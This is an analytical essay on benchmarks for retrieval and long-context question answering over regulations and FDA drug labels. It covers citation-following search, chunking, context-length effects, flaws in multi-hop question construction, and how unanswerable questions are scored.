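One of Ju and Lee's questions is whether a project with a foreign partner needs approval to change its budget, and whether that also applies when an exchange-rate change causes the shortfall. Article 28 of the spending rules matches the question well because it covers international projects. It refers to Article 73, which lists the changes that need prior approval. International projects are only one item on that list, so a search may rank Article 73 low. The answer needs both articles. Approval is necessary unless the exchange rate alone changes the amount.

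Ju and Lee use the term "citation closure" for the complete set of rules that an answer needs. Their benchmark, RegOps-Bench, has 231 questions, with an average of 3.7 citations per question and 844 in total. The citations are to 12 documents, ranging from statutes to a practical manual. 56 of the questions come from a funding agency's official FAQ, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other 175 from them. Software maps the links between articles by recognizing standard phrases, such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree".

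Their search system, RefWalk, works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the question's topic and conditions, such as who is acting, when, and how much money is involved.
2. The software prepares three versions of the question: the original wording, the topic and conditions alone, and both together.
3. An embedding search with the combined version finds 50 candidate articles.
4. Starting from up to ten candidates, the software follows citations one step and adds the articles it reaches, at 70% of the score of the article that led there.
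5. A reranker ranks all the candidates against each version of the question. Each article keeps its best rank of the three, whereas RRF would add them up. The software then lowers the scores of passages from the manual by 30%, because statutes have more authority.

| Method | Recall at 10 | Questions with every rule in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.8% | 25.5% |
| Embeddings | 55.9% | 38.5% |
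| Embeddings and reranker | 57.9% | 39.0% |
| The same, with citations followed | 60.6% | 43.3% |
| RefWalk | 63.8% | 45.9% |

By following citations, RefWalk found every rule for about ten more questions, but it still missed at least one rule for more than half of the 231. On the 57 hardest questions, which combine conditions with complications such as links between documents, it found every rule for 6, compared with 3 for embeddings alone. Keeping the best rank instead of adding ranks raised overall recall by only 0.9 points, and that gain came from a group of 45 questions, so it may be due to chance.

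The benchmark may also favor RefWalk. Ju and Lee used fixed rules to decide which articles each answer needs, and one of those rules follows links between articles, much as RefWalk does. Four practitioners checked 60 of the questions. For a fifth of those questions, at least two practitioners thought the set included unnecessary articles, so some of the articles that the search systems missed may not have mattered.

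Citations between provisions help a search only where the drafters wrote them. *Legal-DC* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese laws and regulations, describes a question about whether buying a drone triggers a duty to register. The search returned passages about purchases but missed the provision that requires owners to register. A person sees that a buyer becomes an owner, but software that relies on citations can't link the two provisions if neither cites the other.

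Drug labels contain many cross-references, usually a section title and number in brackets. FDARxBench's software removes hyperlinks, but a program could still follow the cross-references, as in step 4, wherever the section numbers remain in the text.

### Cutting up the label

Software has to split the label into passages before searching it, and a badly placed split can separate a sentence from the heading that explains it. For example, without its heading, the Wakix dose for slow metabolizers looks like the dose for all adults.

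Adding the heading to every piece of text helps. Singh's best system did this and had a recall at 10 of 0.958, versus 0.937 for the best system that cut the text every 256 tokens regardless of content. Adding headings at two stages did worse, probably because the duplicates took up space. In another test, repeating 32 tokens from one piece at the start of the next raised recall at 5 from about 0.87 to 0.90, but repeating 64 was less effective.

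Splitting a legal text at its own divisions, such as articles, also works better than splitting it at arbitrary points. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, recall was 78% with ordinary pieces, 82% with whole articles, and 85% when the system searched both. FDARxBench already splits labels at subheadings, so its passages should be fairly well divided.

Splitting a document differently also changes which passages are marked as correct, which makes scores hard to compare. Singh avoids this by storing the evidence as text and counting a passage as correct if it contains that text or at least 80% of its words. On drug labels, this method would also give credit for a passage that repeats the fact elsewhere in the label. But it is too loose for doses, because a sentence with the wrong maximum dose could share 80% of the words.

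Adding every valid passage to the gold set has a drawback too, because it gives systems more to find and can lower their recall. When Zhao and colleagues had legal experts judge the decisions retrieved for 30 questions and added the relevant ones to the gold set, recall fell for most systems. Accepting any one of several interchangeable passages avoids this problem.

FDARxBench's scores understate the harm of removing tables. GPT-4o-mini wrote the benchmark's questions from the remaining text, so the missing tables barely affect recall. But an assessor who needs a number from a removed table will not find it with any search method. Tables are also hard to search when they are kept. In Singh's tests, BM25's recall at 5 was only 0.56 on questions that required a table lookup. One could measure the loss by taking 100 facts from tables in the original label files and counting how many still appear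 in the passages.

Leaving out the Highlights means a search program can't lose points for finding the summary instead of the full section. But it also removes a good index to the label, since the program could have matched the question to a short item in the Highlights and then followed the section number to the full text.

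## What document length does to accuracy

The models in FDARxBench do worse on longer labels. For each label, Xiong and colleagues averaged the ten models' full-label accuracy on its factual questions and compared that average with the label's length using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation with accuracy was −0.57 for length in tokens, −0.45 for the number of passages and −0.35 for the number of tables.

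A correlation of −0.57 is strong given that each label has only about 14 factual questions. The labels also vary widely in length, with an average of 7,662 tokens and a standard deviation of 7,543, so the longest label must have at least 15,000 tokens.

### What else differs between long and short labels

A correlation between label length and errors does not show that length causes the errors, because long labels differ from short ones in other ways. A drug with a long label often has several doses, many interactions and special rules for some patients. Questions about it may be harder even for a model that sees only the right passage.

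Long labels probably also contain more correct details that the reference answer lacks, and GPT-5.1 may mark a model down for including them. Models may refuse more often when a label is long, which would lower accuracy even if they never misread a dose. The correlations with the numbers of passages and tables add little evidence, since longer labels tend to have more of both.

Xiong and colleagues could test the first explanation by calculating the same correlation for the gold-passage condition, for which they already have results. If accuracy in that condition still falls as labels get longer, the questions about long labels are harder.

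If length causes errors, four mechanisms are likely. The model may fail to find the right passage, confuse it with a similar one, or overlook it because of its position in the text. It may also find the passage but reason less well because the input is long.

### Adding text while keeping the evidence the same

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the last possibility. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The problems were sums of three numbers from a list of 50, grade-school math problems, multiple-choice exam questions and short programming tasks.

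In a separate run, each model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and only exact copies counted. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the exam questions exactly, the same share as without the essays, but its accuracy on those questions fell from 63% to 39%.

Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. They replaced the essays with blank space, and in another version put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence came right before the question. Finally, they masked the filler, so the model could not read it but it still took up positions in the input. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with about 7,500 tokens, close to the length of an average drug label.

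| Model and task | Score without filler | Essays | Blank space | Blank space before evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding | 96.0 | −59.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 87.8 | −5.4 | −4.7 | −5.6 | −3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam | 63.2 | −21.4 | −15.9 | −12.1 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 57.3 | −20.1 | −12.2 | −7.9 | −22.0 |
| Mistral 7B, adding | 68.0 | −44.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −11.0 |
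| Mistral 7B, math | 70.6 | −27.2 | −12.0 | −7.9 | −4.8 |
| Mistral 7B, exam | 54.1 | −13.9 | −9.2 | −5.5 | −7.5 |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.8 | −17.7 | −4.9 | −6.7 | −8.5 |

The starting scores come from the essay runs, and the other runs started within seven points of them. Accuracy fell in every case, while the share of exact copies in the essay runs never fell by more than eight points. At 30,000 tokens, copying also got worse on some tasks, so "perfect retrieval" describes the shorter inputs better than the longest ones.

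Larger models lost much less accuracy, although Du and colleagues tested them only with blank space. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly but lost 7 points on math, 3 on programming and 1 on the exam. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on math but lost 4 on the exam and 2 on programming.

Claude Sonnet was the exception, falling from 82% to about 15% on the exam questions, below the 25% that guessing would give with four options. Claude probably often failed to reply with just an option number, which the prompt required, and that is a different problem from poor reasoning. The paper also prints identical results for Claude on adding and programming, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong.

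### Similar text does more harm than extra text

What the added text contains may matter more than its length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, bases this argument on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Each token has a score, and the evidence's share of attention is:

share = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^t)

Here s is the score of the evidence, and the sum is over all other tokens, each with score t. Suppose the evidence scores 5 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens score −3 each. The evidence then gets 148 / (148 + 50), or 75% of the attention. Two near-copies of the evidence that score 4.5 each would add 180 to the denominator, compared with 50 from all the irrelevant tokens, and cut the evidence's share to 39%.

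To test this, Liu hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked for the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5 1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest was similar sentences about codes, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Almost all the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave a different code for the same noun. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, five small models were right 97% to 100% of the time when the text had no such sentence, and 25% to 52% of the time when it had at least one. Sentences about other nouns made little difference.

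This test is harsher than reading a drug label because nothing in the text shows which code for the river is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The different doses in a label are usually for different patients. A question that names the patient group therefore has one answer, and the other doses are more like codes for other nouns. But if the question leaves out the group, several doses could be the answer, as with the codes for the river, and long labels contain more of them.

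Liu also shows that masking is a poor way to measure the effect of length. At 32,000 tokens, masked filler cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and models do not encounter such gaps in training.

Blank space is also an unusual input. Adding about 4,000 tokens of it to exam questions lowered the same model's score from 59% to 36%, while the same length of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Du and colleagues' essay results are therefore the most relevant to drug labels, because essays are ordinary prose. However, those results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction.

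Length may still harm reasoning. Liu's code test covers only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and the exam test with neutral text stops at about 4,000 tokens. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. Models such as Qwen3 32B wrote shorter reasoning, possibly with fewer checks, for the same math problems when the input also contained irrelevant text. Their reasoning briefly mentioned that the text was irrelevant, then returned to the problem with no sign of confusion.

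Extra length seems to matter less on simpler tasks. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many small items to process in one prompt. Success rates stayed about the same when irrelevant text more than doubled the length of each item.

### Whether drug labels are long enough to matter

An input of 7,700 tokens is enough to lower a small model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, which was also tested in FDARxBench, lost between 5 and 59 points at about that length in Du and colleagues' essay runs.

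Length is probably not the main reason that FDARxBench scores fall when models receive the whole label. On factual questions, all ten models score between 0.23 and 0.30 lower with the whole label than with the gold passages, and Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.2 both lose 0.28. If length were the main cause, the small models should lose far more than the large ones. The similar drops suggest a cause that affects all the models about equally, such as repeated facts, narrow reference answers or the different instructions.

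Averaging the ten models also hides any differences in how their accuracy varies with label length. A separate correlation for each model would show whether Claude Opus 4.6 has less trouble with long labels than Llama 3.1 8B.

One could test the effect of length directly by padding the gold passages with sections from an unrelated drug's label until the text is as long as the original label. If the prompt stays the same, the difference in accuracy between the gold passages alone and the padded text is the effect of length. The difference between the padded text and the full label is the effect of similar and repeated facts about the same drug.

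The position of the evidence in the document could also affect accuracy. In 2023, researchers found that models made the least use of evidence in the middle of a long text, a weakness that became known as "lost in the middle". Those models are long out of date, and current ones may not share the weakness.

FDARxBench records where each passage appears in the label, which makes it possible to check whether accuracy is lower for passages in the middle. But position and subject are correlated in a label, since dosage comes near the front and clinical pharmacology much later. Separating the two effects would require shuffling the sections.

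### Current models and much longer documents

Most recent tests focus on texts far longer than a drug label. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. The tasks included finding hidden items, combining scattered facts, picking out the passages that answer a question, and understanding code. The table gives overall scores out of 100.

| Model | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 8,000 to 1 million tokens | Relative loss |
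|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each lost less than half as much accuracy as the older model from the same company, so the effect of length is shrinking quickly. The losses were largest on the tasks most like reading a label. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 for finding hidden items and from 75 to 31 for picking out the right passages.

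These scores are of little use for judging accuracy on drug labels, though, because the formula gives more weight to longer texts. On most tasks, the range from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens accounts for less than 7% of the 128,000-token score.

Finding hidden items is now close to solved. The software developer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-item test on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million. Huang and colleagues' hidden-item score comes from the same test, though they may have scored it differently from OpenAI.

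Accuracy on harder tasks still falls as the input gets longer. In GraphWalks, a model must trace connections through a long list of links. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Difficulty also affects accuracy when length is fixed. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly at 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on easier tasks, but their scores dropped sharply on harder ones.

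At lengths closer to a drug label's, strong models do well. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task. With 8,000 tokens of description, most scored above 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96%. The leading proprietary models began to pull ahead of the open-weight ones only at around 32,000 tokens.

Answering questions from documents can also get harder as the documents get longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though one model's accuracy didn't fall at all.

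A 7,700-token label is probably too short for its length alone to cause many errors in the best current models. But these tests start at 8,000 tokens or more, so they cannot measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is given a whole label instead of one short passage.

### Quoting the evidence before answering

As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose that the model first copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, short prompt that contains only that evidence and the question.

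Having Mistral 7B restate the problem raised its accuracy on math problems from 43% to 67% with about 7,500 tokens of essays added, and from 35.5% to 67% with 26,250 tokens. Accuracy also rose without essays, from 71% to 76%, so part of the benefit may come from the restatement itself.

GPT-4o gained less because it had lost less accuracy to begin with. Du and colleagues gave it two sets of questions to answer from a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 89.8% on one set and from 71.4% to 74.0% on the other. The largest gain at any length was 4 points.

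The method depends on the first step, because the model no longer has the full text when it answers. If it copied the general adult dose of Wakix but missed the subsection on kidney impairment, it could not then correct the mistake. A safer version for drug labels would keep the whole label in the prompt and ask for quotations before the answer, but Du and colleagues did not test this.

FDARxBench's prompt has the opposite order, with the answer on the first line and the cited passages on the second. A model that does not reason before replying therefore writes its answer before it selects its evidence. Swapping the two lines would be easy to test. Asking for exact quotations would also help assessors, because simple software can check whether each one appears in the label.

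### The whole label or selected passages

Whether to supply a whole document or only retrieved passages depends on the document's length. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) compared the two using GPT-4o and 2,086 multiple-choice questions on 115 documents of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the whole document, higher than with any retrieval method. Every retrieval method did better as it supplied more text.

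For documents averaging 184,000 tokens, Laitenberger and colleagues tested only retrieval. The best method found relevant pieces of up to 100 tokens and put them back in their original order. GPT-4o scored 93.1% when given 30,000 tokens of these pieces in that order, and 87.8% when they were in order of relevance. Giving it more text did not improve the score. Two systems that summarized the document first were more complicated but did worse than this simple method.

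An average drug label is about a quarter of that 30,000-token limit, so there is little reason to shorten it for a current model. Retrieval makes more sense for documents the size of an environmental impact statement, or for a search across many labels. Even then, supplying plenty of text in its original order is better than supplying a few top-ranked fragments.

Retrieval might still work better than reading the whole label on FDARxBench. For factual questions, the hybrid search places the gold passages in its top five results 76% of the time. If models answered those questions as accurately as they do with the gold passages alone (79%), they would get about 60% of factual questions right (0.76 × 0.79), compared with 53% when they read the whole label.

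That estimate is optimistic because the other four passages could distract the model. The comparison is also biased against the whole label because the two prompts differ. Running the full-label prompt on both the top five passages and the whole label would give a fair comparison.

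## Questions that need two sections of a label

Some facts in a drug label are useful only in combination. For example, the usual dose may be in one section and the adjustment for patients with liver disease in another. FDARxBench's multi-hop questions test whether models can combine such facts. Xiong and colleagues define them as questions that become unanswerable if either section is removed.

One example in their prompt is "What starting dose is recommended for patients with mild hepatic impairment treated for angina?" Hepatic impairment is reduced liver function, and angina is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart. Suppose the dosage section gives a starting dose of 40 mg for angina, and the section on liver impairment recommends half the usual dose, so the answer is 20 mg. A reader who saw only the dosage section would answer 40 mg, and one who saw only the liver section would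 have no number to halve. But if the liver section gave the 20 mg dose directly, it would be enough on its own, so the same question can be multi-hop for one label and not for another.

The test doesn't rule out two unrelated questions joined together. For example, a question about the contraceptive Camrese asks both how long-term use affects the risk of breast cancer and in what form the product is sold. The question seems to pass because removing either section makes a complete answer impossible, but neither answer affects the other. A true multi-hop question needs both sections for a single answer.

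### How FDARxBench builds them

The main text of the FDARxBench paper describes the pairs of sections as random, but the appendix describes them as pairs that often interact clinically, such as pharmacokinetics and adverse reactions. In either case, the software gives GPT-4o-mini one passage from each section, and the model has to write a question even if the passages are unrelated. Two related sections can still yield unrelated passages, such as one on how the kidneys remove a drug and one on rashes.

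The prompt specifies one single-clause question, without "and", about "one decision, not two unrelated facts". Answering it must require a different fact from each section. The prompt also lists pairings to avoid, such as a storage temperature and a maximum dose.

However, one of the prompt's two good examples, the question about an osteoporosis drug in pregnancy, doesn't need two sections. It already states what the drug treats, so the contraindications section is enough to answer it.

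A rule first removes questions that join unrelated facts with "and". An LLM judge then reads both passages, decides separately whether each one supports the answer, copies out the evidence, and decides whether the answer needs both. Another judge looks for forced connections. One question that the filters removed was why patients with a peanut allergy must avoid progesterone capsules "despite its renal excretion of metabolites". But the filters miss many other bad questions. In the small comparison with human ratings, people had rejected four of the six multi-hop questions that the quality filter kept.

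A ban on joined questions is hard to enforce. Of the 50 questions that FDA experts rated for relevance, nine join two questions with "and", and another nine link two subjects with "despite" or "considering". Some of these may not be in the final benchmark, because the sample served to check the filters.

Reviewers identified several questions that make false connections. One question asks how the risk of vitamin B12 deficiency affects the treatment of a metformin overdose. Both subjects matter, the reviewer noted, "but they are not related". Another asks why doctors should be careful with the cancer drug Gleostine in patients with poor lung function, "when considering the risk of secondary malignancies". Lung function matters because the drug can damage the lungs, and that damage is unrelated to the risk of second cancers.

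Reviewers still rated four of the nine questions that join two parts with "and" as fully relevant, including one about the dosage form of aripiprazole and the metabolic changes to monitor. They were judging whether the subject mattered to FDA, so a high rating doesn't show that a question is multi-hop.

### A blood level and a bottle strength

The paper's example of a multi-hop question, about dextroamphetamine, has the same problem. It asks for the peak blood level after a 10 mg dose of the liquid "compared to the available strength of the oral solution". The reference answer gives the blood level as 33.2 ng/mL and the strength as 5 mg/5 mL.

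Both numbers are correct, but comparing them is pointless. The drug is about 30,000 times as concentrated in the bottle as in the blood, a ratio that no assessor needs and the reference answer doesn't calculate. The question joins two factual questions with "compared to", so a ban on "and" doesn't exclude it. A reviewer rejected a similar question that compared the pregnancy rate among users of the contraceptive Lyleq with the absorption of its active ingredient.

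A better question would be "How many milliliters of the solution produced the average peak blood level of 33.2 ng/mL?" In NDCList's *FDA Label for Procentra*, a copy of the label for one brand of the solution, the pharmacokinetics section links that level to a 10 mg dose. The solution contains 5 mg per 5 mL, so the answer is 10 mL. A model has to combine the dose from one section with the strength from another.

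In Medthority's copy of a dextroamphetamine label, the strength appears in the Description section as well as in the passage marked as gold. Removing only the gold passage would leave the answer available, and a model that cited the Description would lose credit even though its source was valid.

A high score on questions like the published example would show that a model can find and report two facts. That is useful to an assessor, but it is not evidence that the model can work out what the facts mean together.

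### Shortcuts

A model can also answer a multi-hop question correctly with only one of its two facts, sometimes because one section of the label contains the whole answer. For example, one of the 50 rated questions asks which dosage forms of the cancer drug Orserdu are available for patients aged 65 and older, but a list of dosage forms answers it without any information on older patients.

Some questions include a fact that the model would otherwise have to look up. For example, one asks why patients with severe liver impairment must not take the muscle relaxant metaxalone, "despite the unknown effects of hepatic impairment on its pharmacokinetics". The model doesn't need to look up the pharmacokinetics to learn that these effects are unknown.

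General medical knowledge can also supply information that a model hasn't been given from the label. It probably helped GPT-5.1 answer about half the multi-hop questions without any document.

Researchers found such shortcuts in HotpotQA, a 2018 set of questions about Wikipedia articles. According to *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), 80% of its questions are "bridge" questions, which often require a reader to identify a person or thing in one passage to find the answer in another. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues built a model that made only one hop, meaning it did not combine information from different passages. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 67, close to that of the best multi-hop models of the time. People who did not see all the necessary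 paragraphs still answered over 80% of the questions.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) introduced the term "disconnected reasoning" for answers that use several facts without connecting them. As a remedy, it added versions of each question with some of the evidence missing. A model got credit only if it also recognized that those versions had too little evidence.

*MuSiQue* (2021) tried to prevent shortcuts by building questions from simpler ones. It linked two questions only if the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other. *ConRAG* (2026) gives the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which requires finding the place before looking up its currency. *MuSiQue* kept a chain only if each later step needed the result of the step before it.

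### Removing one piece of evidence

Current models find ways around even these chains. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, asked three models questions from several benchmarks, then removed the evidence for one step and asked again. They call their measure the behavioral necessity rate:

necessity rate = share of removals that turn a right answer into a wrong one

They calculate the rate for each question that the model initially answers correctly, then average the results. If a question has two pieces of evidence and the model fails without one but not without the other, the question's rate is 50%. As a control, they remove unrelated text of similar length. The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The last row gives results for a version of HotpotQA with plausible but false chains of evidence added.

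| Benchmark | Accuracy with all evidence | With one piece removed | With unrelated text removed | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 81.5% | 16.6% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 87.8% | 44.8% | 86.4% | 48.9% |

On MuSiQue, almost three-quarters of right answers survived the loss of evidence that they supposedly needed.

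Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions. They replaced names with invented ones so that models could not rely on memory, and split some facts into pieces that a reader has to combine. They also added whole chains of facts that lead to a wrong answer. In one example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are in different museums. A model that ignores the family relationship can easily choose the wrong museum.

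The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, and the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. In a smaller test on 73 questions, new names and rewritten evidence raised the rate from 23% to 58%, and adding the false trails raised it to 91%. Drug labels naturally contain false trails because they often give different doses for different patients.

Better questions also separated the models more clearly. Sixteen models scored within 14 percentage points of each other on a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. The gap between the best and worst models was 59 points on 216 questions rebuilt by the same method and in the same format. Questions with shortcuts may be one reason FDARxBench's multi-hop scores don't follow the models' general ability.

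The removal test would be easy to run on FDARxBench because the gold passages are already known. A model would answer each multi-hop question with both gold passages, with each one alone, and with neither, and the rest of the prompt would stay the same. A right answer with neither passage suggests that the model remembered the answer, guessed it, or picked it up from a clue in the question. If the model fails with neither but succeeds with one, that passage was probably enough. The test works better with the gold passages than with the whole label, because another section of the label may repeat the missing fact.

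Removing one passage at a time would not expose the dextroamphetamine question, because each passage holds half the answer. The 2020 work on disconnected reasoning offers a way to catch such questions. As Tao and colleagues describe it, the method combines a model's answers from separate parts of the evidence. If the model can produce the reference answer by reading each passage alone and joining the results, the question does not test whether it can connect the passages.

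### Choosing passages that belong together

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to avoid bad questions by checking the passages before writing anything:

- *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (2026) starts with 14,365 candidate pairs of questions and answers from scientific papers, and rejects 693 that have no relationship such as comparison or causation.
- *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) requires a topic that connects the documents. If there is none, the software starts again with another document.
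- *DocSkill* (2026) has a model summarize every page of a document and then link only pages with an explicit dependency.

Many passages have enough facts for a simple question but nothing to connect them, so the software in *OCC-RAG* (2026) extracts a network of facts and chooses a path through it before a model writes the question. The path fixes the correct answer in advance, so a mistake by the model is less likely to end up in the reference answer.

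The closest precedent for drug labels may be *ViHERMES* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnamese healthcare regulations. Each step from one passage to another follows a legal dependency, such as looking up a definition or tracing an amendment. Cross-references could link passages in drug labels the same way, since a passage that refers readers to the dosage section is more likely to be related to it than a passage chosen at random.

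### What ten models can't show

Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' multi-hop scores with their scores on other benchmarks. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | −0.41 |
| GDPval-AA | Practical work tasks | −0.02 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | 0.12 |
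| CritPt | Research-level physics | 0.21 |

They call the MedQA result "particularly telling". In their view, MedQA tests memorized medical knowledge, while their multi-hop questions require inference from a supplied text. They see the positive correlations as a sign that multi-hop questions share something with tests of new reasoning.

Ten models are too few to support either conclusion. As the paper acknowledges, a correlation across ten models must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.41 about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are about −0.82 to 0.30 for MedQA and −0.55 to 0.69 for Humanity's Last Exam. Both include zero and fairly strong correlations in the opposite direction. Reliably detecting a true correlation of −0.4 would require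 nearly 50 models.

The ten models are not independent either, since nine of them come from four companies. GPT-4o-mini does unusually well on the questions it wrote, and one such model among ten can noticeably lower the correlation with any test of ability. The paper doesn't specify whether the multi-hop scores come from the full-label condition. If they do, differences in how often models refuse would also affect the correlation.

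Even a strong correlation would not show why the scores move together. The removal test takes less work and is more direct, because it changes the evidence and measures the effect on the answer.

### A question that needs three sections

Xiong and colleagues suggest that better multi-hop questions may need more help from experts and more than two sections. One question they propose is whether a dose needs to change when a patient takes the drug with food.

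The label for Zytiga (abiraterone), a prostate cancer drug, could supply a question that needs two sections: "A patient with moderate liver impairment takes a single recommended starting dose of Zytiga with a high-fat meal. Based on the label's single-dose data, how would the expected AUC compare with that of a patient with normal liver function who takes the standard dose on an empty stomach?" AUC is the total exposure to the drug over time.

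The answer combines facts from three places:

- **Dose (section 2):** The standard dose is 1,000 mg once daily, and the starting dose in moderate liver impairment is 250 mg, according to PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Zytiga (Abiraterone Acetate)*. The reduction multiplies exposure by about 0.25, because exposure is roughly proportional to dose in this range.
- **Liver (section 8.6):** Moderate impairment raises AUC about 3.6-fold after the same dose, as PrescriberPoint's copy of a generic abiraterone label shows.
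- **Food (section 12):** A high-fat meal raises AUC about 10-fold after a single dose, according to the label text on DrugCentral. The same section supports the assumption about proportionality.

The expected exposure is 0.25 × 3.6 × 10, or about nine times normal. On an empty stomach it would be 0.9 times normal, so the lower dose roughly offsets the effect of the liver impairment but not that of the meal.

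The numbers also make mistakes easy to diagnose, because each common error leads to a different answer:

| Answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 36 times | Left out the lower dose |
| 2.5 times | Left out the liver impairment |
| 0.9 times | Left out the meal |
| 4.5 times | Used the figure for a low-fat meal |
| 15 times | Used the peak concentration instead of AUC |
| 1.8 times | Used the figure for repeated doses |

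The last mistake is easy to make. In the label text on GlobalRPH, high-fat meals raised exposure only about 2-fold in patients who had taken the drug for seven days.

A grader could give one point for each of the three factors, if the answer cites a passage that supports it, and a fourth for the correct result. An answer of 36 times would then earn two points instead of none. An answer that adds that patients can take Zytiga with food should earn nothing, because the label instructs patients to take it on an empty stomach. The prompt would have to ask for the factors as well as the result, since an answer of only "nine times" would not show the steps.

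Grading the steps also helps catch right answers reached by faulty reasoning. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) found that several leading models of the time answered HotpotQA questions correctly but failed many of the simpler questions within them.

The gold passages must be chosen carefully because the label states some facts more than once. For example, the food passage also contains the empty-stomach instruction, and the liver section may repeat the 250 mg dose. The grader should accept any passage that contains the fact, and a removal test should delete every copy of it. A model might also guess the standard dose from the 1,000 mg used in the liver study, or remember it from training. Changing the doses throughout a test copy of the label would make both shortcuts less useful.

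An expert would still have to approve the calculation. The food study used healthy volunteers, and multiplying the three factors assumes that food has the same relative effect in people with liver impairment. The label doesn't establish that, so the reference answer should describe the figure of nine times as a rough estimate, and an answer that gives the figure with this warning should count as correct.

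## Refusing when the document has no answer

FDARxBench has 3,935 questions that cannot be answered from the drug label. It also measures how often models wrongly refuse the other 13,288. This second measure is needed because a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones.

### A term that the label never mentions

Xiong and colleagues write unanswerable questions from templates such as "What is the threshold value of {biomarker} for initiating treatment with {drug}?" Their software inserts a medical term and searches the whole label for it, ignoring capitalization. If the term does not appear, a language model rewords the question to sound more natural, and an LLM judge checks that the label has no answer. One resulting question is "How should BNP be monitored in patients taking New Day?" The New Day label never mentions BNP, a blood marker of heart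 failure, so the model being tested should refuse to answer.

The search matches literal text, so it would find no mention of BNP in a label that used only the full name, "B-type natriuretic peptide", even if the label gave advice on monitoring it. The question would then wrongly count as unanswerable, and a model that found the advice would lose credit for a correct answer. The LLM judge should catch some of these cases. In the small comparison with human ratings, it rejected both of the unanswerable questions that people had rejected.

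FDA reviewers rated 50 questions for relevance, nine of which appear, from their wording, to come from these templates. In the published ratings, the reviewers marked eight of the nine as irrelevant and one as partially relevant. One of the nine asks what role "HealthMart" plays in treating inflammatory markers, and the reviewer commented, "Not about a drug?"

These questions are also easy to refuse, since a model only has to detect that a word is missing. Assessors are more likely to ask about a subject that the label covers without giving the fact they need. For example, a label may describe a drug's absorption in detail but contain no study of the drug taken with food. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their templates may not capture the variety of real unanswerable questions.

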